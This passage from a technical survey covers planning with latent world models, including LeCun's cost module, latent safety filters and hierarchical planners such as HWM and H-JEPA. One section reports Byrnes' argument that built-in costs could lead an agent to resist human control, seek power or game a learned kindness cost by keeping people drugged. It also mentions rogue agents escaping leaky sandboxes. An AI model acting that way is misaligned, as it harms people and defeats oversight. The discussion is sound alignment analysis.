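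The mismatch also affects the training data. The data records the planner's actions, but the policy may choose actions the agent has rarely tried, so recorded outcomes seldom correct their value estimates. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) finds that TD-MPC2 persistently overestimates values on complex locomotion tasks and links this to its poor results on many humanoid tasks. It proposes keeping the policy close to the recorded actions. Overestimation does not always hurt performance. TD-MPC2 does well on some tasks despite it, and an excess shared equally by all the end states cancels out when the planner compares them.

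*Dream-MPC* (2026) reports the opposite error, with value estimates that were too low. In its test, BMPC's stronger policy controlled a simulated running dog, and TD-MPC2's value models estimated the rewards it would earn. A version of TD-MPC2 trained without planning gave nearly the same estimate for every episode, and that estimate was far too low. The version trained with planning was much closer, especially in episodes with low rewards, but still too low. MPPI's random candidates probably helped by leading the agent to try actions that the policy undervalued. BMPC's own estimates were the most accurate.

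These two findings are compatible because a value model can overrate the policy it was trained for and still underrate a much better one. Planning during training reduces the underrating by adding better behaviour to the recordings. This requires the agent to collect new data, so it can't help a planner trained only on fixed recordings.

### LeCun's cost module

The cost module in LeCun's 2022 architecture has a similar division between an immediate cost and a learned estimate of what follows. For a state $s$, the total is

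$$C(s)=\sum_i u_i\,\mathrm{IC}_i(s)+\sum_j v_j\,\mathrm{TC}_j(s).$$

The terms $\mathrm{IC}_i$ form the intrinsic cost, which engineers hard-code and training does not change. LeCun's examples for a robot include excessive force on its body, dangerous heat, low battery and human pain, along with drives to stand up, explore and seek human company. The terms $\mathrm{TC}_j$ form the critic, a trainable part that predicts future intrinsic cost.

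To train the critic, the agent stores each state with its time and intrinsic cost. It later retrieves a state $s_\tau$ and the intrinsic cost from a later moment, $\tau+\delta$, and reduces the error

$$\lVert \mathrm{IC}(s_{\tau+\delta})-\mathrm{TC}(s_\tau)\rVert^2.$$

In this simple version, the critic predicts the cost at one later moment. LeCun notes that it could instead predict a discounted sum, which would make it the counterpart of TD-MPC2's value estimate with the sign reversed. With the critic, the agent doesn't have to run long rollouts, and the critic can direct it towards a subgoal.

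LeCun argues that the intrinsic cost must be immutable to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". In Meta AI's summary of the design, the built-in costs include violating hard-coded behavioural constraints, and LeCun has since called such fixed safety terms guardrails. In a Paris talk, partly transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that are "controllable and safe by design" and contrasted them with language models, which developers make safe by fine-tuning. At an event described by Brown University (2026), he argued that choosing an action without being able to predict its consequences might be dangerous.

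The 2022 paper argues that an agent which acts only to minimise a known cost over predicted outcomes will avoid any outcome to which it assigns a high enough cost. It also argues that specifying an objective is easier and more robust than programming behaviour, because the agent can adapt when conditions change. These are claims about a design, and the paper contains no experiment that tests them.

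The formula gives weaker protection than the word "guardrail" implies. A classical constraint rules out any plan that violates it, while a term in a sum can be outweighed by other terms. If spilling coffee on someone adds 10 to the cost but reduces the cost elsewhere by 12, the planner will choose the spill. A penalty of 100 would prevent that, but the engineer has to know in advance how much a bad plan could reduce the other terms. The configurator, the module that prepares the agent for each task, also adjusts the weights $u_i$ so that the agent can focus on different subgoals. If it can set the weight of a fixed term near zero, that term will have little effect on which plan is chosen.

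### Choosing the built-in costs

Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, accepts that LeCun's architecture might lead to controllable AI. But in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), he objects that LeCun does not explain which intrinsic cost would achieve this, and that nobody knows how to write such a cost for a highly capable agent.

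Some of LeCun's examples give an agent reasons to resist human control. An agent with a cost for low battery has a reason to make sure people cannot refuse to recharge it. An agent with a cost for pain has a reason to prevent people from causing it, and a curious agent has a reason to get access to new things without permission. Byrnes argues that removing these three terms would not be enough, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more power and resources. An agent may also be unable to learn without curiosity.

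The terms for kindness are even harder to specify, because someone has to turn "human joy" into a calculation. In the most obvious method, which Byrnes considers, people rate each frame of video from the robot for signs of joy, praise and pain. Engineers then train a network on the ratings, freeze it and install it as an intrinsic cost. An agent could score very well under this method by keeping people drugged and grateful.

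Byrnes traces the difficulty to two learned parts that must work far outside their training data. The frozen network has to rate situations unlike any that people labelled, and the critic has to predict the cost of plans unlike any the agent has tried. The search makes both problems worse because it looks for plans with unusually low cost, and the network or the critic will be wrong about some of them. The sorting example showed this reversal on a smaller scale, and researchers have measured it for errors in predicted states. A penalty for unfamiliar plans might help, but Byrnes thinks the obvious versions would also stop the agent from learning or inventing anything new.

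A reader objected that the intrinsic cost in LeCun's design takes latent states as input, not raw video. Byrnes replied that this may ease the first problem but makes labelling harder, since people cannot easily tell what a latent state represents. He also pointed out that latent states change as the encoder learns. For example, a fixed term might penalise a robot whenever the seventh number in its latent state, which tracks the gripper's height, exceeds 2. If further training moves the height to the twelfth number, the term will penalise something else. Designers would have to freeze the encoder too, or refit the term that was supposed to be immutable.

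Another commenter suggested slowing the world model's learning so that the cost terms and the people supervising them can keep up. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023) proposes adding a module called an "Altruism Controller". According to the post, the result would not be provably safe, but neither are other practical approaches, including training on human feedback.

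In recent public statements, LeCun treats loss of control as an engineering problem. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LeCun blames incidents with rogue AI agents on leaky sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them. *图灵奖得主杨立昆*, published by the Chinese finance site 金融界 (2026), reports that he said in Seoul in October 2026 that the incidents mainly exposed flaws in existing safeguards and that better architecture and safety engineering can control the risk.

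These answers do not specify the missing cost function. If engineers can find bad cost terms in tests and fix them before an agent is dangerous, LeCun's confidence is reasonable and the vagueness of a 2022 position paper matters little. Byrnes doubts that testing will be enough, because engineers who fix one failure still don't know what a wider search will find next. His argument rests on thought experiments, so it has no more empirical support than LeCun's.

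### Writing a limit over latent states

Robot experiments with fixed constraints use much simpler rules, such as keeping a gripper low or avoiding an obstacle. Even these are hard to write in terms of latent states. "Stay below 9 cm" is one inequality if the state includes the height, but a latent state is a list of unlabeled numbers.

The usual solution is a failure classifier $\ell$, a network trained on labelled examples to output a negative number for latent states that show a failure. It does not flag states where failure has not yet happened but is already unavoidable. In the doubling system with limited inputs, for example, a state of 2 is well below a failure limit of 10, but no permitted input can keep the system from passing that limit.

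*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) therefore trains a safety value, which in its simplest form satisfies

$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\;\max_a V\big(P(z,a)\big)\Big\}.$$

$V$ is negative if the state is a failure or if every available action leads to one. A safety filter checks each action that a policy or planner proposes and substitutes a safer one when $V$ gets too low. The latent state has 544 numbers, too many to compute $V$ exactly, so the method learns an approximation from imagined rollouts. *AnySafe* (2025) trains the filter on many possible limits, each given by an image, so a user can change the limit by supplying a picture of what to avoid, much as a goal image shows what to reach.

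The filter depends on the classifier, the predictor and the approximation of $V$, and all three can be wrong. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a world model whose training data did not include a robot entering a certain failure region. When the robot approached that region, the model predicted that the robot would jump to a safe place. The filter relied on this prediction, so it could miss even failures that the classifier was able to detect. The paper proposes also treating states as failures when the model is too uncertain about them.

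According to *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026), a filter set to accept very few failures also refuses safe actions when the latent state lacks the information needed to tell them from unsafe ones. If 50 safe and 50 unsafe situations have the same latent state, a filter has to accept all 100 or refuse all 100. A better classifier cannot fix this, but training the world model on safety labels or adding a separate encoder for safety might.

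A different approach gives the agent a budget for expected safety cost. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that such a budget cannot replace a check on whether a plan is permitted. An agent with a safety cost of 0 in 99 runs and 100 in one run has an average of 1, which meets a budget of 1. SafeDreamer adds a budget to a Dreamer-style world model by penalizing safety cost and adjusting the penalty's weight during training. *Towards Safe World Models* considers SafeDreamer's results stronger evidence than tests of the model's predictions alone, but they still depend on the learned costs, the accuracy of the latent states and how well the benchmark's limits match real hazards.

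*Physical AI* (2026) recounts some evidence on safety limits from policies trained without world models. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks with hazards, agents trained only for reward scored well but broke the limits. Methods that adjust a penalty for unsafe behavior stayed within the limits more consistently than a well-known alternative, but neither approach guarantees that any single run is safe.

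The robot-arm experiment by Nath and colleagues tests a limit in a learned world model more directly. Applying the height limit to the predictions helped, but most of the benefit came from adding a margin for prediction error.

*JEPA-Shield* (2026) makes the same point about predicted safety values, which can be favourable even when the real robot is about to break a limit. Its method converts the rollouts of a frozen world model into physical movements, estimates unsafe areas from the current image and adds a margin based on measured errors. Under its assumptions, the robot keeps to the limits with a stated probability at the end of each block of actions, for a finite number of blocks. The guarantee does not apply within a block. It also assumes that the robot starts with a safe backup plan, because a planner with hard limits needs a fallback when every candidate breaks one.

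## Planning at two time scales with macro-actions and subgoals

A hierarchy extends the planning horizon without a value estimate, so it does not need a reward for each task. The upper level plans a few long steps, and the lower level finds the basic actions to carry out the first one.

### Why two levels shrink the search

Suppose an agent has ten possible actions at every step and needs 15 steps to reach its goal. A flat planner that checks every sequence compares $10^{15}$ sequences. Now suppose a hierarchical planner's upper level chooses among ten macro-actions, each standing for five basic actions. Three macro-actions cover the 15 steps, so the upper level compares $10^3$ sequences. The lower level plans only the first five basic actions, so it compares $10^5$ sequences. One round of planning therefore compares 101,000 sequences, and three rounds compare at most 303,000.

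With $b$ basic actions, $M$ macro-actions, $H$ steps and stretches of $k$ steps, the count per round falls from $b^H$ to

$$M^{H/k}+b^k.$$

Longer stretches make the upper search easier and the lower search harder. With stretches of three steps, the example needs $10^5+10^3$ candidates, the same total as before. With stretches of one or fifteen steps, one level has to do the whole search, so using two levels doesn't reduce the number of candidates.

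The upper level saves computation by considering only ten of the 100,000 possible five-action sequences. It can find a route only if some of those ten can be combined into one. Suppose the ball behind the wall has macro-actions that move it exactly 10 units, either along the wall or at right angles to it. Three moves along the wall take it to the door 30 units away. If the door were 35 units away, the ball would stop at 30 or 40 and never line up with the opening, however thoroughly the upper level searched. The upper level must also predict correctly where each macro-action leads, and the lower level must be able to get there.

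### Training the upper level

HWM, the system in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, learns its macro-actions from recordings. Researchers at Meta and three research institutions released it in April 2026, building on three existing world models: V-JEPA 2-AC for a real robot arm, DINO-WM for Push-T, and PLDM for mazes. Each model's existing predictor becomes the lower level. HWM adds a second predictor that predicts over longer time steps, and an action encoder that turns a sequence of actions into a macro-action.

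In training, HWM first chooses a few images from a recording as waypoints. For the robot arm, it takes a stretch of a third of a second to four seconds and picks three waypoints, the middle one at a random time. For Push-T, it picks five waypoints from a stretch of 25 to 70 actions. For the mazes, it picks seven waypoints, ten timesteps apart.

The action encoder $A$ reads all the basic actions between two waypoints and compresses them into one short list of numbers. If $t_k$ is the time of waypoint $k$, the macro-action is

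$$m_k=A(a_{t_k},\dots,a_{t_{k+1}-1}).$$

On the robot arm, a macro-action has four numbers, while eight basic actions have 56 in total. Because the spacing varies there, four numbers must be able to represent either a short movement or a long one.

The upper predictor $P_2$ receives the latent states and macro-actions up to waypoint $k$ and predicts the latent state at the next waypoint. With $N$ waypoints, the loss is the average absolute error

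$$\mathcal L=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\lVert P_2(z_{t_1},m_1,\dots,z_{t_k},m_k)-z_{t_{k+1}}\rVert_1.$$

This is teacher forcing with longer steps. The maze version uses a rollout loss instead. Training adjusts $P_2$ and the action encoder $A$ together, so $A$ learns to keep whatever helps predict the state at the end of the stretch. Nobody has to label the stretches or divide them into skills such as "grasp" and "lift".

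In HWM, the upper level passes down a latent state as a subgoal, and the lower level plans the basic actions to reach it. HWM has no network that turns a macro-action back into basic actions.

### One round of planning

The planner encodes the current image as $z$ and the goal image as $g$. The upper level then searches for the $H$ macro-actions whose rollout ends closest to the goal:

$$m_1^*,\dots,m_H^*=\arg\min_{m_1,\dots,m_H}\lVert \hat z_H-g\rVert_1,$$

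where $\hat z_H$ is the last state that $P_2$ predicts. The first predicted state of the best plan, $s=P_2(z,m_1^*)$, becomes the subgoal. The lower level searches for $h$ basic actions whose own rollout ends as close as possible to $s$. Both predictors use the same encoder, so the lower level can compare its predictions with the subgoal directly. The agent carries out the start of the lower plan and takes a new image, and both levels plan again. The lower level never uses the later states of the upper plan, because the upper level replaces them when it replans.

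Basic actions have a known range, but the numbers in a macro-action are defined only by the network that produced them. If the search strays too far from the macro-actions in training, $P_2$ must make predictions for movements unlike any it was trained on. HWM therefore stores the last 4,096 macro-actions from training, uses their mean and spread to initialize the upper search, and limits each number to the range between the 2nd and 98th percentiles of the stored values.

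The search uses CEM on the robot arm and Push-T, and MPPI in the mazes. The levels replan after every action on the robot arm, every 25 actions in Push-T and every four timesteps in the mazes. The upper level's planning horizon shrinks during the episode. For Push-T goals 75 actions away, it starts at five macro-actions and falls by one every 25 actions, to a minimum of one. In the hardest mazes, it starts at 47 macro-actions, and the lower level plans directly for the goal during the last 15 timesteps.

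On the robot arm, flat planning looks six actions ahead, which requires choosing 42 numbers. HWM first chooses eight numbers for two macro-actions, then 14 for two basic actions. With the paper's settings, a flat plan takes 36,000 rollouts and 216,000 predictions, while an HWM plan takes 98,000 predictions, nearly all in the upper level. The predictors at both levels have the same architecture.

### A robot arm with one goal image

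The robot tests used a Franka arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. In the main task, the arm had to pick up a cup or a box and put it somewhere else. The planner received one picture of the finished task, along with the gripper's position and orientation in that picture. The researchers ran each of ten start and goal layouts five times, giving 50 trials per object. They also tested seven drawer tasks five times each.

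These tasks resemble the problem of the ball behind the wall. To move a cup, the gripper must first go down to it, which can increase the distance to the goal image. A flat planner with a short horizon tends to move the empty gripper towards its final position instead. HWM's upper level scores only the state after its last macro-action, so its plan can pass through an intermediate state that is farther from the goal.

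The researchers also ran three trained policies on the arm. One, Octo, accepts a goal image. The other two, π0-FAST-DROID and π0.5-DROID, are vision-language-action models, which output actions based on camera images and a written instruction.

| Method | Goal | Cup | Box | Drawers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HWM | Image | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| Flat V-JEPA 2-AC planner | Image | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Octo | Image | 0% | 0% | 43% |
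| π0-FAST-DROID | Text | 52% | 18% | – |
| π0.5-DROID | Text | 68% | 36% | – |

The lower level of HWM has the same architecture and training data as the flat planner, so the first two rows isolate the effect of adding the upper level. The effect is large, but the 50 trials are weaker evidence than 50 independent trials would be, because repeating a layout nearly always gave the same result. In the cup task, HWM succeeded in all five trials on six layouts, four of five on another, one of five on another and none on the remaining two. The published 95% confidence interval of 55% to 82% treats the trials as independent, but they cover only ten layouts, so the interval is too narrow for the success rate on new layouts. On drawers, HWM always solved five of the seven tasks and never solved the other two, while the flat planner always solved two.

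The comparison with the language-conditioned policies is uneven. The π models had a second camera on the robot's wrist, but a written instruction specifies a position less exactly than a picture does. The researchers tried seven wordings, and several produced the wrong action, including one that sent the cup to a shelf in the background. The wording that worked was "put the cup on the plate", so the researchers put a plate at the target position for these models only. The π models also have no drawer results, because Octo broke the drawer during its test. On the cup, 68% and 70% are effectively the same. HWM's lead on the box is larger, and it trained on about one seventy-seventh as much data, but the test cannot separate the effect of planning from the effect of the goal's format.

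### Push-T and unfamiliar mazes

The simulated tests varied the distance to the goal. For Push-T, the start and goal came from the same recording, 25, 50 or 75 actions apart. The maze agent trained on 25 random layouts and was tested on 20 new ones, with routes of 5 to 8, 9 to 12 or 13 to 16 grid cells. The table also includes HIQL, a hierarchical policy trained on the same kind of recordings. One part proposes subgoals and another acts to reach them, without search.

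| Task | HIQL | Flat planner | HWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T, 25 actions | 55% | 84% | 89% |
| Push-T, 50 actions | 30% | 55% | 78% |
| Push-T, 75 actions | 20% | 17% | 61% |
| Maze, 5–8 cells | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Maze, 9–12 cells | 73% | 84% | 95% |
| Maze, 13–16 cells | 48% | 44% | 83% |

The upper level helps little with near goals, which the flat planner already reaches, but helps a lot with far ones. On the farthest goals in both tasks, the flat planner, which plans at a single time scale, did slightly worse than HIQL, a trained policy.

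The size of the maze gain is uncertain. Another table in the same paper gives the flat planner 63% on the hardest mazes instead of 44%, which would cut the gain from 39 percentage points to 20.

HWM can also reduce planning time. The researchers varied the number of candidates and search rounds and plotted success rate against planning time. On Push-T with goals 50 actions away, HWM matched the flat planner's success rate in as little as a third of the time. This saving does not apply to the table's results for goals 75 actions away, which use settings chosen for success rate. With those settings, the flat planner makes 300,000 predictions for its first plan, while HWM makes 240,000, half of them with an upper predictor three times as large.

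### Which parts matter

Long steps work well only if the actions are compressed. When the researchers replaced the learned macro-actions in the mazes with basic actions joined end to end, success fell from 95% to 52% on medium routes and from 83% to 37% on the longest ones, below the flat planner in both cases. A maze action has two numbers, so ten joined actions have 20, while a macro-action has eight. A plan of 47 upper steps therefore has 940 numbers to optimize instead of 376.

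A hand-made summary is short but can lose information. On the robot arm, the researchers tried describing each stretch of actions by the gripper's total displacement. A gripper that goes down 10 cm and comes back up has zero displacement, the same as one that never moved. The researchers compared displacements with learned macro-actions by measuring, without running the arm, how closely the first planned movement matched the correct one. The cosine similarity between the directions of the planned and correct movements was 0.88 with learned macro-actions and 0.80 with displacements.

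Macro-actions can also contain too much information. When each macro-action had fewer than four numbers, the upper level often failed to find a valid plan for the arm. With more than four, it found valid plans, but their subgoals were harder for the lower level to reach because they required a detour. Four numbers worked best because they could describe a route but not subgoals that needed complicated movements. Designers have to find the right size by trial.

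HWM has more parameters than the flat planners, so the researchers also tested larger flat models.

| Model | Parameters | Medium distance | Far distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T, flat | 44 million | 55% | 17% |
| Push-T, larger flat | 98 million | 35% | 15% |
| Push-T, HWM | 94 million | 78% | 61% |
| Maze, flat | 54,000 | 85% | 63% |
| Maze, larger flat | 178,000 | 82% | 59% |
| Maze, HWM | 182,000 | 95% | 83% |

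The larger flat models did no better than the small ones, so the additional parameters do not explain the gain.

In the last test, a person prepared pictures of the grasp to replace the predicted subgoals. With these pictures, HWM and the flat planner each succeeded in 80% of attempts with each object. With its own predicted subgoals, HWM had succeeded in 70% of attempts with the cup and 60% with the box. Octo reached only 20% and 10% with the prepared pictures, so a good subgoal does not help much if the lower level cannot carry it out.

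A subgoal also has to be a state the agent can be in. In *Learning Goal-Conditioned Subgoals through Frozen Hierarchical World Models* (2026), Xiang and Liu replaced HWM's upper level with evenly spaced points on the straight line between the current and goal latent states. This method succeeded at most 4.7% of the time on four simulated tasks, compared with 35% to 72% for HWM. A point halfway between two latent states may correspond to no real scene, or to one on the wrong side of a wall.

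### Results from other groups

Several groups have since run or rebuilt HWM, and most found that it outperformed a flat planner, though often by less than first reported. Xiang and Liu tested versions of HWM that Zhang and colleagues had trained on top of LeWorldModel. HWM scored 51% against the flat planner's 26% at moving a cube, 72% against 40% in a four-room environment, and 35% against 18% at steering a four-legged robot through a maze. On Push-T, it scored 49% against 47%. The upper search took between 18% and 71% of the total running time.

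Two papers repeated the Push-T test at the original distances. *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared HWM with DINO-WM, as the original paper did. *Mind the Gap* (Caselli, Massafra and colleagues, 2026) left a trained LeWorldModel unchanged and added an upper level that follows HWM's design.

| Test | Planner | 25 actions | 50 actions | 75 actions |
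|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Flat | 84% | 16% | 0% |
| Zhou and colleagues | HWM | 96% | 46% | 14% |
| Caselli and colleagues | Flat | 94% | 53% | 18% |
| Caselli and colleagues | Two levels, free upper search | 89% | 39% | 15% |
| Caselli and colleagues | Two levels, restricted upper search | 89% | 64% | 33% |

When Zhou and colleagues tested HWM at 75 actions, it succeeded in 14% of trials, far below the original 61%. Their flat planner also did much worse than the original at 50 actions, so the test conditions probably explain part of the difference. When they chose the start and goal at random instead of taking both from one recording, HWM succeeded in 2% of trials and the flat planner in none.

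Caselli and colleagues first found that adding the second level made planning worse at every distance. To find the cause, they gave the lower level real future states from the recording as subgoals, and success at 50 actions rose to 73%. The lower level could therefore reach good subgoals, but the upper level was not supplying them. The upper level's search could choose macro-actions unlike any in the recordings. When they made it sample near recorded macro-actions, the hierarchy outperformed the flat planner at 50 and 75 actions. HWM limits its search to the usual range of each number in a macro-action for the same reason.

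Their macro-actions have 32 numbers, compared with four on HWM's robot arm, which leaves more room for such mistakes. For the best result at 50 actions, the upper level also had to plan only once and keep the same list of subgoals for the whole episode. At 75 actions, keeping the list gave 22% and replanning gave 33%. A fixed list gives the lower level a steady direction, but it prevents the upper level from correcting a bad prediction. On the cube task, where the flat planner's performance declined less with distance, even the free search beat it at 75 actions, by 67% to 53%.

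Other tests used longer or more varied tasks. *Beyond a single latent space* (Zhao, Yue and colleagues, 2026) lists scores of 31% for HWM and 20% for a flat LeWorldModel on Push-T goals 100 actions away. In *FF-JEPA*, Masip, Swinnen and colleagues (2026) rebuilt HWM on their own world models and compared it with a flat planner that used the same models. A simulated four-legged robot reached its target in a building in 29% of trials with HWM and 5% with the flat planner. On Push-T, the block covered 41% of its target area with HWM and 15% with the flat planner. On LIBERO-Goal, a set of kitchen tasks for a simulated arm, HWM succeeded in 5% of trials and the flat planner in 4%, a difference of one trial in 94.

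The user dobri420 published *vjepa2-hwm*, an independent reimplementation of the robot-arm version, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Its reported results are mixed. For goals three seconds away, the direction of the hierarchical planner's first planned movement had a cosine similarity of 0.116 with the recorded one, compared with 0.079 for the flat planner. Both are close to zero, the average for a random direction. In a simulated reaching task, both planners failed all 20 attempts, although the hierarchical planner moved the arm from an average of 12.9 cm away from the goal to within 9.9 cm of it.

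Using real future states as subgoals raised the similarity only to 0.124, so better subgoals would hardly have helped. The lower planner was the obstacle because it chose movements of almost zero length at the start of an episode. Caselli and colleagues found the reverse. Unlike the original, the reimplementation trained on DROID alone, started the upper predictor from the lower one's weights, and added a loss for recovering the gripper's displacement from the macro-action. Its failure therefore does not refute the 70% on the real arm, but no other group has reproduced that result here.

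### Failures and limits

Most of HWM's failures on the robot arm were near misses or errors in judging depth. The researchers suspect that the upper level's coarse predictions leave out details the lower level needs for precise movements. This explanation is consistent with the gap between predicted and hand-made subgoals, which was larger for the box than for the cup.

They also note that success still falls with distance for every method they tested, including their own. Another limit is that they choose waypoints at random or at fixed intervals, so a waypoint may fall in the middle of a movement instead of at a useful moment such as the grasp. A method that finds such moments could supply better waypoints without changing the rest of the system.

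The upper level also receives no signal when it picks a subgoal the lower level cannot reach, a weakness LeCun conceded in his own scheme. Kögel and colleagues prevent this with contracts, but HWM has no equivalent. After a failed attempt, the upper level replans from a new image, but if the scene has hardly changed, it may choose nearly the same subgoal again. The researchers suggest feeding the lower level's results back into the upper search.

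A remaining concern with HWM is that both levels share one latent space. This makes it easy to pass subgoals down, but the upper level has to predict and compare every detail the lower level needs, including details irrelevant to a distant goal. In a controlled comparison by Zhang and colleagues, HWM had higher average success than the flat planner in all four environments, so two time scales help even with a shared space. Giving each level its own space helped further in some of the environments.

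## Giving each level its own representation

In the ant maze, one of Zhang and colleagues' simulated tasks, a four-legged robot has to walk to the place shown in a goal image. The level that controls the legs needs every joint's angle to choose the next torques. An upper level that plans 100 actions ahead doesn't need the angles and can hardly predict them, but it still has to try because HWM's levels share a latent space.

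H-JEPA, which Zhang and colleagues released in October 2026, gives each level its own latent space. An upper level can then drop what it cannot predict over its longer step, as in LeCun's 2022 design. LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss the same principle in science in *Learning Abstractions*. The ideal gas law can predict the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume because it leaves out the position and speed of every molecule.

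### Why training removes unpredictable detail

Nobody tells H-JEPA which details to drop. Suppose an upper level's latent state is the single number

$$z=p\cos\theta+q\sin\theta,$$

where $p$ is the robot's position, $q$ is the angle of one leg, and training chooses $\theta$. The two quantities are independent and each has a variance of 1. SIGReg, the penalty from LeWorldModel, keeps the variance of $z$ at 1 as well, so the encoder cannot reduce the prediction error by shrinking $z$. If the position after a long step is predictable and the leg angle is not, the average squared error is at least $\sin^2\theta$. The loss is lowest at $\theta=0$, where the latent state contains only the position. Over a short step the leg angle is predictable too, so a lower level gains nothing by dropping it.

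The same pressure can remove something the planner needs, as it did with the robot arm on DROID before Zhang and colleagues added the action-recovery loss.

### Training all the levels together

Level 1, at the bottom, is LeWorldModel, and each of its steps covers five actions. In the ant maze it also takes the robot's joint readings as input. Level 2 encodes every second latent state of level 1, level 3 encodes every second latent state of level 2, and so on, so one step covers 5, 10, 20 or 40 actions depending on the level. If $m_t^{(1)}$ is level 1's code for a block of five actions, the levels above it follow the rule

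$$z_t^{(\ell)}=E^{(\ell)}\big(z_{2t}^{(\ell-1)}\big),\qquad m_t^{(\ell)}=A^{(\ell)}\big(m_{2t}^{(\ell-1)},\,m_{2t+1}^{(\ell-1)}\big).$$

The upper encoders $E^{(\ell)}$ are small two-layer networks that take one latent state from the level below as input, rather than an image. The action encoder $A^{(\ell)}$ combines two codes from the level below into a macro-action of four numbers.

Each level has its own predictor, which learns by teacher forcing, and its own SIGReg penalty. Leaving out the two earlier states that the predictors also receive, the loss for $L$ levels is

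$$\mathcal L=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big(\big\lVert P^{(\ell)}(z_t^{(\ell)},m_t^{(\ell)})-z_{t+1}^{(\ell)}\big\rVert^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}\big(z^{(\ell)}\big)\Big).$$

HWM adds an upper level to an already trained world model. H-JEPA instead trains all its levels together from scratch, so a prediction error at level 3 also changes the encoders at levels 1 and 2, which supply level 3's input.

Deeper stacks need longer recordings. Each training clip must contain four states at the top level, so it must be at least 16 frames long for one level, 31 for two, 61 for three and 121 for four.

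### Comparing a prediction with a subgoal from another space

The top level searches for macro-actions whose rollout ends closest to the goal image's latent state at that level. As in HWM, the first predicted state of the best plan becomes the subgoal $s$ for the level below. But the lower level's predictions are now in a different space from the subgoal, so the planner passes them through the upper encoder before measuring the distance. For a lower level that looks two steps ahead, the search is

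$$\min_{m_0,\,m_1}\big\lVert E^{(\ell+1)}\big(\hat z_2^{(\ell)}\big)-s\big\rVert^2.$$

If the upper encoder drops the leg angles, every pose that puts the robot in the right place has the same cost, and the lower level can use whichever pose is easiest to reach. In HWM, the lower level has to match the subgoal's leg angles as well.

Every level searches by gradient descent from many random starts, and the upper levels keep to the usual range of macro-actions in the training data, as HWM does. The robot carries out ten actions before all the levels plan again.

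The search is much smaller than a flat planner's. Each action in the ant maze consists of eight torques. At the start of an episode, the flat planner looks 23 steps (115 actions) ahead, so it must choose 920 numbers. A three-level planner looks 100 actions ahead at the top level, where it chooses 20 numbers for five macro-actions. It then chooses 8 numbers for two macro-actions at level 2 and 80 for two blocks of basic actions at level 1, for a total of 108.

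### What each level keeps

To find out what the levels retain, Zhang and colleagues froze the trained models and trained small networks to recover physical quantities from the latent states. In the ant maze, the robot's position was easy to recover at all four levels, but the state of its body became harder to recover at each level up. In a separate test in *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) also recovered the position from the third level's latent states, using a linear formula that explained 99.8% of the variance.

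The second navigation task has four rooms and two dots. The agent controls one dot, and the other wanders by itself and jumps to a random place every 35 actions on average. Only about one level-1 step in seven includes a jump, so level 1 can usually predict where the wandering dot will be. Level 4 usually can't, because its steps of 40 actions are longer than the average time between jumps. As expected, the wandering dot's position faded at the higher levels and the agent's position did not. This helps planning because the goal image shows both dots, and no action can move the wandering dot to its position in the image.

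In other environments the levels keep nearly the same information. Zhang and colleagues measured how fast each part of a scene typically changes and divided the fastest rate by the slowest. In a representative ant recording, the ant's position took about 35 level-1 steps to complete one cycle of movement and its body took about 4, a ratio of roughly eight. The ratio was between 3.1 and 12.7 in the ant maze, the four rooms and recordings of a simulated humanoid, where the fast part was harder to recover at level 2 than at level 1. It was only 1.2 to 1.6 in Push-T, the cube task and DROID, where level 2 lost little. An arm and the object it is moving change at similar speeds, so there is no fast-changing detail to remove.

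Six datasets are too few to show that the difference in speed is the cause. Fast motion can be predictable, like the second hand of a clock. All three datasets with low ratios also involve handling objects, so something else about manipulation could explain the result.

### Success by depth

Zhang and colleagues tested each model on 50 tasks per environment and averaged over three training runs. They chose the number of candidates beforehand on other tasks, under a limit on computation per episode. In *WARP-JEPA*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) later trained their own 30 H-JEPA models with the official settings. The table compares the two groups' success rates with the original gradient planner.

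| Environment | Trained by | One level | Two levels | Three levels | Four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant maze | Zhang and colleagues | 18% | 39% | 73% | 63% |
| Ant maze | Li and colleagues | – | 45% | 59% | 62% |
| Four rooms | Zhang and colleagues | 41% | 81% | 96% | 80% |
| Four rooms | Li and colleagues | – | 83% | 92% | 91% |
| Moving a cube | Zhang and colleagues | 32% | 47% | 60% | 55% |
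| Moving a cube | Li and colleagues | – | 48% | – | – |
| Push-T | Zhang and colleagues | 40% | 45% | 17% | 0.7% |
| Push-T | Li and colleagues | – | 41% | 15% | 0.1% |

A second level helped in every environment, and a third helped further in the ant maze. The three-level planner also needed less computation than the flat one. The drop from 73% to 63% with a fourth level may be chance, since the standard errors are 3.5 and 7.7 percentage points, and Li and colleagues found no peak at three levels. The planner's random starts also add variation. Liu and colleagues ran one trained three-level model three times on the same tasks, and it solved 68%, 80% and 68% of them.

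On the cube task, the three-level model plans with only two levels, because the goals are just 20 actions away and the planner skips any upper level that has only one step to plan. The rise from 47% to 60% therefore cannot come from planning at a third level. It may come from how the extra level changes the training of the lower ones, or from the different numbers of candidates in the two searches.

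Much of the benefit of going beyond two levels may come from making the gradient search easier. When Li and colleagues kept the same ant-maze models but replaced most of the gradient search with networks that propose plans, success was 79% with two levels, 81% with three and 84% with four.

### Too little data for deep stacks

Planning on Push-T got worse with a third level and failed almost completely with a fourth. Zhang and colleagues think the likely cause is a lack of training data. Push-T recordings average 125 frames, so they yield few 61-frame clips and hardly any 121-frame clips. In each pass through the data, the three-level model trained on 58% as many clips as the flat model, and the four-level model on 14%. In the other environments, the three-level model trained on 75% to 88% as many. Li and colleagues instead suggest that the four-level model failed because a top step of 40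 actions is too coarse to capture contact with the block.

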